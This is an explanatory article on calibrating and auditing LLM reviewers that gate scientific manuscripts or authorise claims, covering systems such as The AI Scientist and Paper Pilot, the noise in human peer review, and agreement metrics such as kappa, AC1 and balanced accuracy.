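# Calibrating and auditing LLM reviewers that gate manuscripts or authorise claims

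## What does an LLM reviewer decide in a scientific writing system?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Scientists use these models to search the literature, write code, draft papers and, increasingly, review drafts. An LLM reviewer is a language model prompted or trained to score a manuscript, criticise it, or accept or reject it. Some LLM reviewers do the same for a single claim. They are modelled on human peer review, in which specialists read a paper submitted to a journal or conference and advise the editors on whether to publish it.

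Peer review has too few reviewers for the number of papers submitted. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 17,491 the year before (Boos, 2026, *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*). Automated systems could add many more. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research process, describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It also finds that such systems produce plausible work faster than anyone can verify it. An LLM reviewer is an obvious stopgap, and several paper-writing systems have one built in.

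How much an LLM reviewer matters depends on how its output is used. Many writing systems have gates, points that a manuscript, a section or a claim must pass before work continues. At a gate, an LLM reviewer can advise a person who then decides, produce a score that triggers a rule someone wrote beforehand, or issue a binding verdict that the system acts on directly. Bad advice may waste a few minutes of an attentive reader's time, while a bad binding verdict can end a sound project or let a false result through.

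### One manuscript, from idea to release

Researchers working on an imaginary paper about mapping floods from satellite images want to hand over as much of the work as they can to AI. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that covers the whole process of producing a machine-learning paper. Researchers start it with only a general topic prompt, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

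The system can reject the flood paper at the first step. It generates ideas, searches Semantic Scholar (a database of scientific papers) for each one, and discards any idea that is too close to existing work. If the model wrongly labels the flood idea "not novel", the project ends before anyone runs an experiment, and no later reviewer can correct the mistake.

If the idea survives, the system writes code and tries many versions of the experiment. Code that crashes goes back for debugging. When the code runs, a second model that can read images inspects the plots and sends the attempt back for flaws such as a missing legend or a misleading axis. The experiments run in four stages. At the end of each stage, an LLM judge picks the most promising attempt to carry forward, and the system abandons the others. These verdicts are binding, and they come well before the step people usually call review.

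The system then drafts the manuscript and passes it to the final reviewer. If the system has a revision loop, the reviewer can send the flood paper back for rewording or new experiments. Kong and colleagues warn that early errors can grow in later stages. For example, a bug in the flood code can produce a wrong number in a results file, which the manuscript then reports. A reviewer who reads only the sentence reporting that number has little information with which to detect the error.

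### Advice to a person

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) gives the LLM reviewer much less power. It is a set of prompts and procedures for writing an applied-science paper section by section in an ordinary chat model. One person, the manuscript owner, is accountable for the paper and must approve the work at eight gates.

| Gate | What the owner approves | Examples of what blocks it |
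|---|---|---|
| G1 Scope | Topic, target journal, domain | No journal chosen; unclear domain |
| G2 Literature | The set of sources | Missing bibliographic details; unsupported source |
| G3 Method | Description of the method | Unverified implementation detail |
| G4 Evidence | The evidence behind the claims | Untraceable figure; unsupported number |
| G5 Claims | Each scientific claim | Fabricated result; overclaim; unmarked inference |
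| G6 Reviewer override | What to do with the LLM reviewer's recommendations | Suspected drift; recommendation without support |
| G7 Section | The section as a whole | Open placeholder; citation gap |
| G8 Final release | The complete manuscript | Unapproved section; incomplete references |

The LLM reviewer may comment on structure, coherence, citations and gaps, and flag unsupported claims, but it has no authority to approve anything. Jha and colleagues reserve four decisions for the owner: whether the science is valid, whether the methods are adequate, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the manuscript is sent out. At G6 the owner accepts or overrides the reviewer's recommendations. The owner must override the reviewer in certain cases, such as when it contradicts evidence the owner supplied, misrepresents a cited source, approves an unsupported claim or removes a statement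 of uncertainty.

This division of labour is unusually explicit. *Agon* (2026), which describes another autonomous research system, says that most such systems call the human a supervisor or collaborator, but few define where human judgement is required. However, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no built-in mechanism to enforce Paper Pilot's gates, so enforcement depends on the prompt and the owner's discipline, and Jha and colleagues concede that it may be brittle. Their worked example is the paper describing Paper Pilot, which they wrote using the system. They do not yet have a case study from an outside group.

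Conferences have tried the advisory role at much larger scale. Boos reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly marked AI review, and that the organisers deliberately left out numeric scores and accept-or-reject recommendations. Advice can still shape what people do. In a trial at ICLR 2025, another major machine-learning conference, reviewers received optional LLM feedback on their own reviews. *Agon* reports that 26.6% of 18,946 reviewers revised their text, usually making it longer and more specific, with no statistically significant change in acceptance rates. That is reassuring for this kind of advice, but it is weaker evidence about advice such as "this claim lacks evidence", which bears directly on the person's decision.

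### A score that triggers a rule

Boos proposes a protocol for a health-science journal in which LLM scores determine whether a manuscript goes on to human reviewers. Software first removes hidden text and anything that identifies the authors. Three LLMs running on the journal's own machines then score the manuscript from 1 to 5 on methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and citation integrity. Each model must write its reasons before giving a score. The manuscript passes if the mean across the three models is at least 3.5 and no criterion has a mean below 2. Otherwise it goes back to the authors with the models' combined feedback.

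The second condition prevents high scores on some criteria from making up for a very low score on another. If the flood paper had criterion means of 4.5, 4.5, 4 and 1.7, its overall mean would be about 3.7, but it would still fail because of the 1.7.

A manuscript that passes the screen goes to three human reviewers, who know that it passed but never see the scores. Boos hides the scores to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's earlier judgement. The editor sees the human and machine assessments and makes the final decision.

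By default, the models can pass a manuscript forward or ask for revision, but can never finally reject it. Authors may opt in to a stricter policy, under which the system returns a manuscript without human review if two of the three models score the same criterion below 3.5. The system checks this condition before the pass rule. Suppose the models give the flood paper 4 on everything, except for two scores of 3 for statistics. Its mean is about 3.8, which passes under the default policy but fails under the stricter one. A 3 on that criterion means "broadly appropriate, minor concerns". It seems harsh for two such scores to fail an otherwise good paper, and this option in effect makes the score rule a binding verdict.

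Boos writes that every manuscript will eventually reach a human reviewer or editor unless its author withdraws it, but the default policy does not ensure this. A manuscript that keeps scoring below the threshold keeps returning to its author, and the protocol sets no number of rounds after which a person steps in, so the effect on that author is much like a rejection.

Boos calls the thresholds in the rule working values, has not piloted the protocol on real manuscripts, and says the numbers need checking against the decisions of human reviewers and editors. In a system like this, the LLM supplies the score, but whoever set the threshold at 3.5 has already made a large part of the decision, without yet knowing what a score of 3.5 from these models indicates about a manuscript.

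### A verdict that binds

The AI Scientist's final reviewer decides whether to accept or reject a manuscript. Yamada and colleagues built it on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. The model receives text extracted from the manuscript's PDF, along with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. Besides the decision, it returns scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence level, and lists of strengths and weaknesses.

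The system does this five times with the same model and prompt. The reviews differ because the model's output is partly random. The same model then receives all five reviews and acts as an area chair, the senior person at a conference who weighs a paper's reviews. Its instructions are to be "critical and cautious", look for consensus and write a meta-review, which contains the final decision.

Running one model five times reduces the effect of randomness, but it does not catch a flaw that all five runs miss. Boos asks for three independent models partly for this reason, and still expects some overlap between them because open models often train on similar data. The AI Scientist's reviewer also reads only the finished paper, without access to the experiment logs, and does not search the literature. Yamada and colleagues report that it agrees with real conference decisions about as well as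 two human committees agree with each other, though the human figure comes from a different set of papers.

Despite the verdict's form, people decided which manuscripts to submit in the system's best-known test. Yamada and colleagues sent three generated manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, chosen by people who had checked the fit of the idea, the code and the formatting. With its default prompt, the reviewer put all three below the bar for a top conference, so the workshop would have received none of them if the verdict had been binding. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference. When Yamada and colleagues adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, the reviewer put one manuscript above the bar, and the workshop's human reviewers also scored that one highly enough to accept. Three papers are too few to judge whether the adjusted prompt works well.

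In *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark of automated research systems, the LLM reviewers' verdict was binding. *MLReplicate* submitted 37 machine-written papers to the automated review pipeline of ICAIS 2025, a conference for AI-written research, where three reviewer models assessed each paper. The pipeline accepted ten. Human experts then reviewed only those ten for the study, so it can't show whether any of the 27 rejected papers deserved to pass.

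### Passing a manuscript and authorising a claim

So far, LLM reviewers have mostly gated whole manuscripts. A reviewer can also do claim authorisation, which means deciding whether a single statement has enough evidence to be included in the paper.

A manuscript can pass review even when its claims are unsound. The ICLR workshop manuscript passed with scores of 6, 7 and 6 from its human reviewers. When Yamada and colleagues examined its code, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which makes the reported accuracies hard to trust. The paper also credited the wrong researchers with inventing the LSTM, the type of neural network it studied.

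Paper Pilot handles claims separately, at G5. An LLM splits each drafted section into candidate claims, gives each claim one of four labels, and tries to match it to evidence. For the flood paper the labels might work like this:

- A *grounded fact* has direct support in the cited literature or in evidence the owner supplied. "The model found 91% of flooded pixels" qualifies if it links to a results file.
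- An *inference* is an interpretation that someone has drawn from the evidence, such as "the method should also work on river deltas".
- An *assumption* is something the draft needs and nobody has verified, for example that the river gauges were accurate that week.
- A *placeholder* marks information that is required and missing, such as the training time.

A claim needs a label, a pointer to its evidence and the owner's approval before it can pass. Internal drafts may contain assumptions and placeholders, but the final version may not unless the owner explicitly accepts them as limitations. Later edits may not turn an assumption into a fact without flagging the change. The model suggests labels, and the owner can change any of them.

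"Grounded" here means traceable, which is weaker than true. In their own demonstration, Jha and colleagues counted the manuscript owner's statements to the system as grounded fact. They have not measured how often the LLM labels claims correctly or how many claims it fails to extract. A claim it fails to extract gets no label and no check unless the owner notices that it is missing.

*ARIS* (2026) describes a more mechanical version of this job. A reviewer model starts a fresh conversation, so that earlier discussion can't influence it, and compares the manuscript's quantitative claims with the raw result and configuration files. It assigns each claim a status such as exact match, acceptable rounding, number mismatch or missing evidence. This is a narrower task than judging whether a paper is good, and a person can check the results against the files. The system also reviews whole drafts.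 Kong and colleagues cite a reported overnight run in which it removed unsupported claims while its review score for the draft rose from 5.0 to 7.5.

### Words for a reviewer's mistakes

Whatever the reviewer's role, evaluating it requires a few terms, which a shop that buys used phones can illustrate. An inspector writes down the percent chance that each phone will still work in a year. The shop puts phones marked 70 or higher up for sale and recycles the rest.

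*Discrimination* is how well the marks separate good phones from bad ones. An inspector who marks every good phone 40 and every bad one 30 discriminates perfectly, but no phone would reach the shelf because the marks are poorly calibrated. *Calibration* is how well a number matches what it is supposed to express. If an inspector is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 phones marked 80 will last the year.

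The *false pass rate* is the share of bad phones that reach the shelf, and the *false block rate* is the share of good phones that go to recycling. For papers, Yamada and colleagues call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

The *base rate* is the share of incoming phones that are good. It affects what fraction of the phones on the shelf are bad, even when the inspector's skill stays the same. Suppose the inspector passes 20% of bad phones and blocks 10% of good ones. If 90 of 100 incoming phones are good, the shelf ends up with 81 good phones and 2 bad ones. If only 10 are good, it ends up with 9 good phones and 18 bad ones.

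The qualities a reviewer needs depend on the gate. The AI Scientist's judge picks the best of several experiments, so it mainly needs discrimination, the ability to rank better work above worse. Boos's rule compares a score with a fixed threshold of 3.5, so it also needs calibration. If the models score too high, weak manuscripts will pass even when the models rank them correctly.

In Paper Pilot, Jha and colleagues require calibration and audit of the reviewer, especially where its output influences a gate or a claim. They suggest logging each recommendation next to the owner's decision, since repeated disagreement could point to leniency, overconfidence, an unfamiliar field or reviewer drift. Drift here means a change over time in how the reviewer judges comparable work. They leave a measure of drift and a protocol for monitoring it to future work, and their experiments tested how models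 draft and revise text, not the reviewer. "Suspected drift" is a reason to stop at G6, but the owner has no instrument for detecting it. The log alone could not show that the reviewer is at fault, because the owner may be wrong when the two disagree.

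## Which human judgement should a reviewer be measured against?

To judge whether an LLM reviewer is at fault, we have to choose a human reference, the human judgement to compare its output with. The six main candidates measure different things, so an LLM reviewer can match one closely and do badly on another.

| Human reference | What it measures | Gate it can help validate | What it leaves out |
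|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject decisions | Whether a committee wanted the paper at its venue | A verdict on whole manuscripts, if the gate has a similar bar | The reasons for the decision |
| Mean reviewer scores | How highly several readers rated the paper | A score threshold on the same scale | Disagreement hidden by the average |
| Expert grades for single criticisms | Whether each comment is correct, important and well supported | Advice to an owner, or comments that trigger a revision | Flaws that nobody raised |
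| Preference between two reviews | Which review a reader thinks is better | No pass-or-fail gate; it can help choose a tool for advice | Whether either review is right |
| Planted errors | Whether the reviewer finds a known mistake | A claim or evidence gate, for errors of that kind | Novelty, importance and other kinds of error |
| The manuscript owner's decisions | What the accountable person did | A gate meant to follow that owner's standards | Whether the owner was right |

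Suppose a conference rejects the flood-mapping paper as unoriginal, although every number in it is correct. Researchers who use that decision as their reference will count the paper as one that should fail, but a gate that only checks numbers should pass it. Conversely, The AI Scientist's workshop manuscript satisfied its human reviewers despite the overlap between its training and test data. An LLM reviewer that rejected the manuscript for that flaw would be counted as wrong if the workshop's decision were the reference.

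Mean scores keep more information than decisions because they show how close a paper was to the acceptance cutoff. Checking a threshold like Boos's 3.5 requires mean scores from human reviewers who used the same criteria and the same 1-to-5 scale. Means can hide disagreement, since scores of 3, 3 and 9 have the same mean as three scores of 5.

Two reviewers can recommend rejection for different reasons, one of which may be wrong. Experts can catch this by grading each criticism separately, but that takes a lot of their time.

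An experimenter who plants errors in a manuscript knows what the reviewer should find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference manuscripts and left the contradicting evidence in place, so that a careful reader could find each one. Such a test can measure false passes at a gate that checks claims against evidence. The experimenter also needs sound manuscripts to measure false blocks.

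The owner's decisions take no extra work to collect if the system logs them, and they reflect the standards the gate is supposed to apply. But they usually come from one person, and an owner who sees the reviewer's verdict first may follow it.

The evaluation of the QED Score, an AI metric for biology preprints, shows how much can depend on the choice of human judgement. According to The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*, the biologist Oded Rechavi and his team compared the score with the rank of the journals that later published almost 3,000 of the preprints, and found a positive correlation. They then paired papers that the score and journal rank ordered differently, since papers on which the two measures agree cannot show which is better. Blekhman, in *My Peer Review of The 1%*, objects that journal rank is a poor proxy for quality, so outperforming it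 proves little. He wants the score compared with independent reviews by experts in the field.

### How often two committees disagree

Conference decisions are a convenient reference because many are public, but they are noisy. NeurIPS measured the noise twice by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees.

In the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence (2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*) split the 2014 reviewers into two groups at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*) repeated the experiment in 2021 with a separate random split for each paper, and did not tell the committees that a second copy of the paper existed.

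| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete outcomes | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
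| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Cortes and Lawrence report 25.0% for the 2014 split decisions, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%, the figure that Beygelzimer and colleagues use. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and counts them as agreement. Excluding them raises the share of split decisions to 26.6%.

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had used another committee. This is consistent with the 23% disagreement rate because both figures describe the same 203 split decisions. Most submissions are rejected, so the split decisions are a small share of all papers but a large share of the accepted ones.

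Some of the disagreement is harmless because the papers were borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs to explain the 203 split decisions and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of answers, the chair said the paper was borderline. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline accepts and rejects as agreement, the disagreement rate dropped to 16.0%.

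Other cases matter more for a gate. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

The two committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special recognition, and only three papers appeared on both lists. These lists would be a very poor reference for testing whether an LLM can identify outstanding work. Flags for ethical concerns overlapped just as little. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common.

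Beygelzimer and colleagues think the 2021 experiment's results may have been skewed somewhat because some authors, who knew they had two sets of reviews, put more effort into answering the more favourable set. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the set with the higher average score.

Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find where the noise comes from. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts:

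score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general harshness or generosity + the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing the harshness term, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share, so the model predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between two single reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence compare this with the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' mean scores. But averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel much of the personal opinion and raise the correlation to about 0.75, so the real committees were noisier than the model predicts.

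These experiments cover one machine-learning conference. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated agreement from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in computer science, physics, medicine and the social sciences between 2017 and 2025. They took two papers from the same conference and checked which one got the higher score from, say, the first reviewer on each paper's list. Reviewers in a different position on the lists favoured the same paper 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

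This is agreement between independent reviewers on which of two papers is better, but generally no single person compared the two. The first reviewer of one paper is usually a different person from the first reviewer of the other, so differences in harshness add to the noise. Two people who had each read both papers might agree more often.

Few conferences will run double reviewing, so a way to estimate noise without extra reviews would help. *The Review Lottery* (2026) does this from ordinary ICLR records for 2017–2025. One of its simulations of two committees closely reproduces the 23.0% disagreement rate from NeurIPS 2021. This is encouraging, though NeurIPS offers only two experimental results to check against.

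### The highest agreement a perfect reviewer could show

Suppose that, out of 100 papers, every committee would reach the same decision on 54 and decide the other 46 by coin flip. Two committees would then disagree on about 23 papers, as they did in 2021. A perfect reviewer, one that always gives the verdict most committees would give, would match a given committee on the 54 clear papers and about half of the rest, or about 77% overall.

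The noise might instead affect every paper equally. If each committee departs from the verdict most committees would reach about 13% of the time, two committees again split on about 23% of papers. The perfect reviewer would then agree with one committee 87% of the time. The true limit for 2021 lies somewhere between 77% and 87%, depending on how many papers were coin flips, so the perfect reviewer would seem to be wrong on 13% to 23% of papers.

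The same arithmetic gives limits for the other references. For mean scores, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the correlation between two committees.

| Human reference | Agreement between humans | Limit for a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 decisions | 74.1% | 74–85% |
| NeurIPS 2021 decisions | 77.0% | 77–87% |
| NeurIPS 2014 mean scores | correlation of 0.55 | correlation of about 0.74 |
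| NeurIPS 2021 final mean scores | correlation of 0.59 | correlation of about 0.77 |
| Which of two papers is better | 61.0% | 61–73% |

These limits assume that the human judgements are independent and come from the same pool of people. "Perfect" here means knowing what most committees would decide. A reviewer that judged soundness perfectly could score lower, because committees also consider novelty and interest.

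Agreement between two humans is therefore the minimum to expect from an LLM reviewer, not the maximum. A reviewer that captures the view humans share, without any one person's quirks, can agree with a human more often than a second human does. Bao and colleagues likewise call their 61.0% a floor that any reliable model should exceed. They trained a model that exceeded it, with up to 69% for biology, but on the different task of predicting which of two research ideas a scientist would rate higher. The same person rated both ideas, so those ratings probably contain less noise than the conference scores.

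A high agreement rate can also mean very little. In 2021 the committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the duplicated papers. A program that rejected every paper would therefore have agreed with them 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the two committees agreed with each other.

Researchers can raise the limit by collecting more human reviews for each paper. In simulations by Cortes and Lawrence, extra reviewers made decisions more consistent, but each one helped less than the last. Better-paid reviewers may also help, but *Just Ask the Model*, which compares OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with paid expert evaluations, still treats the experts as a noisy reference.

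### Preferred reviews and correct verdicts

Some researchers ask which of two reviews is better instead of using scores or decisions. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University did this in a 2026 study that has not yet been peer-reviewed. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. Times Higher Education reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of their comparisons.

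The editors judged only 10 randomly chosen pairs. If each editor judged all 10, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements, which are not independent because they cover the same 10 pairs. The result for every other pair depends on GPT-5.5 alone.

King and Worthington argue that some journals could stop using human reviews by default. An author would submit the paper, an AI review written with the journal's official prompt, and a response to that review. The editor could run a second AI review with private prompts and call in a human reviewer only when necessary. King says that peer review could then take a week and a half, and that AI reviews avoid the politeness of people trying not to offend each other. He and Worthington also warn that AI tends towards conventional ideas and that widespread AI review could make science more uniform.

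The political scientist Musgrave thinks the study's sample is too small to support its claims. His most serious objection is that the judges never saw the papers. They could tell whether a review was clear, detailed and well organised, but had little way to check whether its criticisms were true. He also notes that AI models tend to prefer AI-written text and that the study had no placebo test. Such a test could involve rewriting the human reviews in an AI's style, without changing their content, to see whether the preference shrinks. Musgrave took some of these points from a review of the study that he had Claude Opus 5.5 write, but whether they hold depends on the study's design.

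*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a larger survey of the AAAI-26 pilot, which avoids part of the problem because it includes authors, who know their own papers. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, and 53.9% found them useful. However, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed.

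A reviewer can reach the wrong verdict by missing a single point. Suppose one reviewer of the flood paper makes eight sensible comments about figures, baselines and wording, and recommends a pass. Another writes only three lines, pointing out that the test images came from the same floods as the training images. An editor who has only the reviews may well prefer the longer one, even though the paper should fail because of the overlap.

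Preference can also show only which of two reviews is better, and both may recommend the wrong decision. The human reviews in King and Worthington's study came from Harvard IQSS's *rapidPeer*, a service that gives authors feedback before they submit to a journal, so no journal decision depended on them. The study supports using AI reviews as advice to authors, but it does not show how often papers passed by an LLM reviewer deserve to pass.

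### Contaminated papers and mismatched versions

Public conference data can make an LLM reviewer look better than it is. If the model was trained on a paper, its reviews or the final decision, the model may reproduce the recorded answer instead of evaluating the paper. Researchers call this contamination.

Alharbi avoided training-data contamination by using submissions to ICLR 2026. The deadline was in September 2025, after the training data ended for both models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Those papers and decisions are now public, so they may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. A late deadline also doesn't help if the reviewer can look up the decision on the web.

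Planted errors reduce the risk, because the altered sentence did not exist when the model was trained. But a system could still find the original paper online and compare it with the altered copy, as Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imitation*.

The other mistake is to compare reviews of different versions of a paper. OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's reviews, shows the revision history only to authors and organisers. The public file for a rejected paper is the version that human reviewers read, but for an accepted paper it is the final version, which the authors prepared after reading the reviews. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the reviewed versions of accepted papers and recovered only 16.

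This mismatch distorts the comparison. The LLM reviewer sees accepted papers after revision and rejected papers before it, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The page header of a final version can also name the venue that accepted it, and Alharbi cropped these headers out. But if a human reviewer asked for a missing experiment and the authors added it, the LLM reviewer will seem to have overlooked a problem that no longer exists.

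A writing system can avoid the version problem by saving the exact draft that each person and each model reviewed. It can also test a reviewer on unpublished manuscripts, as long as nobody has used them to train the model.

### Is imitating human reviewers the right goal?

Even a clean reference may be the wrong target. Teo and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on whether LLM reviews resemble human ones. They want LLMs to help human reviewers with slow, demanding work such as finding errors, and they think evaluations should measure that directly.

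In a 2008 experiment described in GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, human reviewers found 27% of the errors planted in medical papers. Claude Opus 5.5 recently found 96% in the same papers. The human figure may be too low, since nobody asked the reviewers to list every error and some may have stopped at the first fatal one. Still, an LLM that imitated those reviewers perfectly would miss most of the errors.

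More generally, Cortes and Lawrence write that "consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. When they looked up citations about seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation with review scores among accepted papers, and a weak but real correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers that they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. For a gate meant to stop weak work, this is more reassuring than the disagreement rates suggest.

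The alternatives to imitation also have problems. Teo and colleagues had an LLM plant 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 conference papers. They mapped each paper's claims and evidence to separate errors near the main claim from errors in minor details. People checked 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding text, which could make those easier to find than natural mistakes. The benchmark also cannot test whether a study matters or whether its method suits the question. Teo and colleagues still compare their system's scores with human scores.

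In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use later citations as an outside standard. Their system searches for review criteria that predict how many citations a paper will receive in its first year. They acknowledge that citation habits differ between fields and that people can inflate the counts. A false result can also attract many citations, and a reviewer that gates manuscripts must decide before the first-year count is available.

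*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that checks such as reproducibility and preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) are proxies for good science, and that their value depends on assumptions people should state openly. The same applies to planted errors and citations, so measuring a reviewer against them instead of human judgement still relies on assumptions, though different ones.

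*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) suggests that a journal could randomly vary which reviewers receive an AI report, then compare how much the reviewers disagree. This can show how the report affects reviewers even when no one knows which papers are good. But more agreement wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because reviewers who all read the same mistaken report may also agree more.

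A gate has to separate work that should pass from work that should not, and an LLM reviewer's own verdicts cannot define that difference. The standard has to come from outside the reviewer, though Teo and colleagues are right that it does not have to be resemblance to a typical review.

The right reference depends on the question. If a flood-mapping paper reports that its model found 91% of flooded pixels, the number can be checked against the results file, and human opinion adds little. Deciding whether floods in one country are enough evidence to recommend a method worldwide requires judgement. For that question, the best available reference is probably the judgement of several hydrologists who read the same draft independently, without seeing the LLM's verdict, and apply the standard the gate is meant to enforce. They will sometimes disagree, and the evaluation should report how often.

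## Which measures show whether a reviewer is fit to control a gate?

Suppose several hydrologists judge 40 of 100 flood-mapping manuscripts sound and 60 unsound. An LLM reviewer gating the same manuscripts passes 32 of the sound ones and 18 of the unsound ones.

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Unsound | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

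These counts cover only verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching verdicts don't show how good a reviewer's comments are.

### Accuracy and the two error rates

The reviewer is right about 32 sound manuscripts and 42 unsound ones, which gives it an accuracy of 74%. A program that blocked everything would have an accuracy of 60%, so 74% is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy also adds together two kinds of mistake that have very different consequences at a gate. It is more useful to separate them:

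- The false pass rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%.
- The false block rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%.
- The share of passed manuscripts that are sound is 32 out of 50, or 64%.

Statisticians usually report the rates of correct decisions instead of the error rates. Sensitivity is the share of sound manuscripts that the reviewer passes (80%), and specificity is the share of unsound ones that it blocks (70%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 75%. A program that blocks everything or passes everything gets 50%. Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, rescales balanced accuracy so that a useless reviewer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, and this reviewer scores 0.50.

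The 64% matters most to whoever receives the passed manuscripts, but it depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between LLM judges. In one example, two judges check 1,000 items for rule violations, and 83 of the items contain one. Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B misses 36 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge.

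That makes sense for their purpose of comparing how often different AI models break a rule. An imperfect judge shrinks the true difference between two models to J times its size, so a higher J makes the difference easier to see. For a gate, the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Replacing B with A would catch 16 more violations and raise 64 more false alarms, so A is the better gate only if a missed violation is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy doesn't measure that harm, so anyone evaluating a gate should report both error rates next to it.

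### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa tries to remove this kind of agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the hydrologists and the reviewer would agree if they kept their pass rates of 40% and 50% but gave their verdicts independently. They would both pass a manuscript 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time and both block it 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48.

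Kappa is normally well below raw agreement, so a gap between them does not by itself indicate a problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLM judges in medicine, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and presents the gap as an effect of one category dominating. But these figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, which is roughly what two evenly used categories produce. If the study had only two categories, most of the gap comes from kappa's ordinary correction for chance agreement.

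A dominant category can have a much larger effect on kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Almost all of the trials randomised individuals. The evaluators' agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04.

Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative in such cases. It uses the same formula as kappa but computes chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two pass rates. For the 100 manuscripts, q is 0.45, chance agreement is 49.5%, and AC1 is 0.49, almost the same as kappa. When nearly everything falls into one category, q(1 − q) approaches zero, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. AC1 was 0.88 for the clinical trials.

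Zec and colleagues conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. For a gate, this is bad advice. Suppose the next batch has 90 sound manuscripts and 10 unsound ones, and compare the original reviewer with a lenient one that passes almost everything:

| | Original reviewer, first batch | Original reviewer, next batch | Lenient reviewer, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: passed / blocked | 32 / 8 | 72 / 18 | 88 / 2 |
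| Unsound: passed / blocked | 18 / 42 | 3 / 7 | 10 / 0 |
| Agreement | 74% | 79% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| AC1 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% | 49% |

The lenient reviewer is worthless as a gate because it passes every unsound manuscript. It still has the highest agreement and AC1, whereas its near-zero kappa correctly reflects its failure to stop unsound manuscripts.

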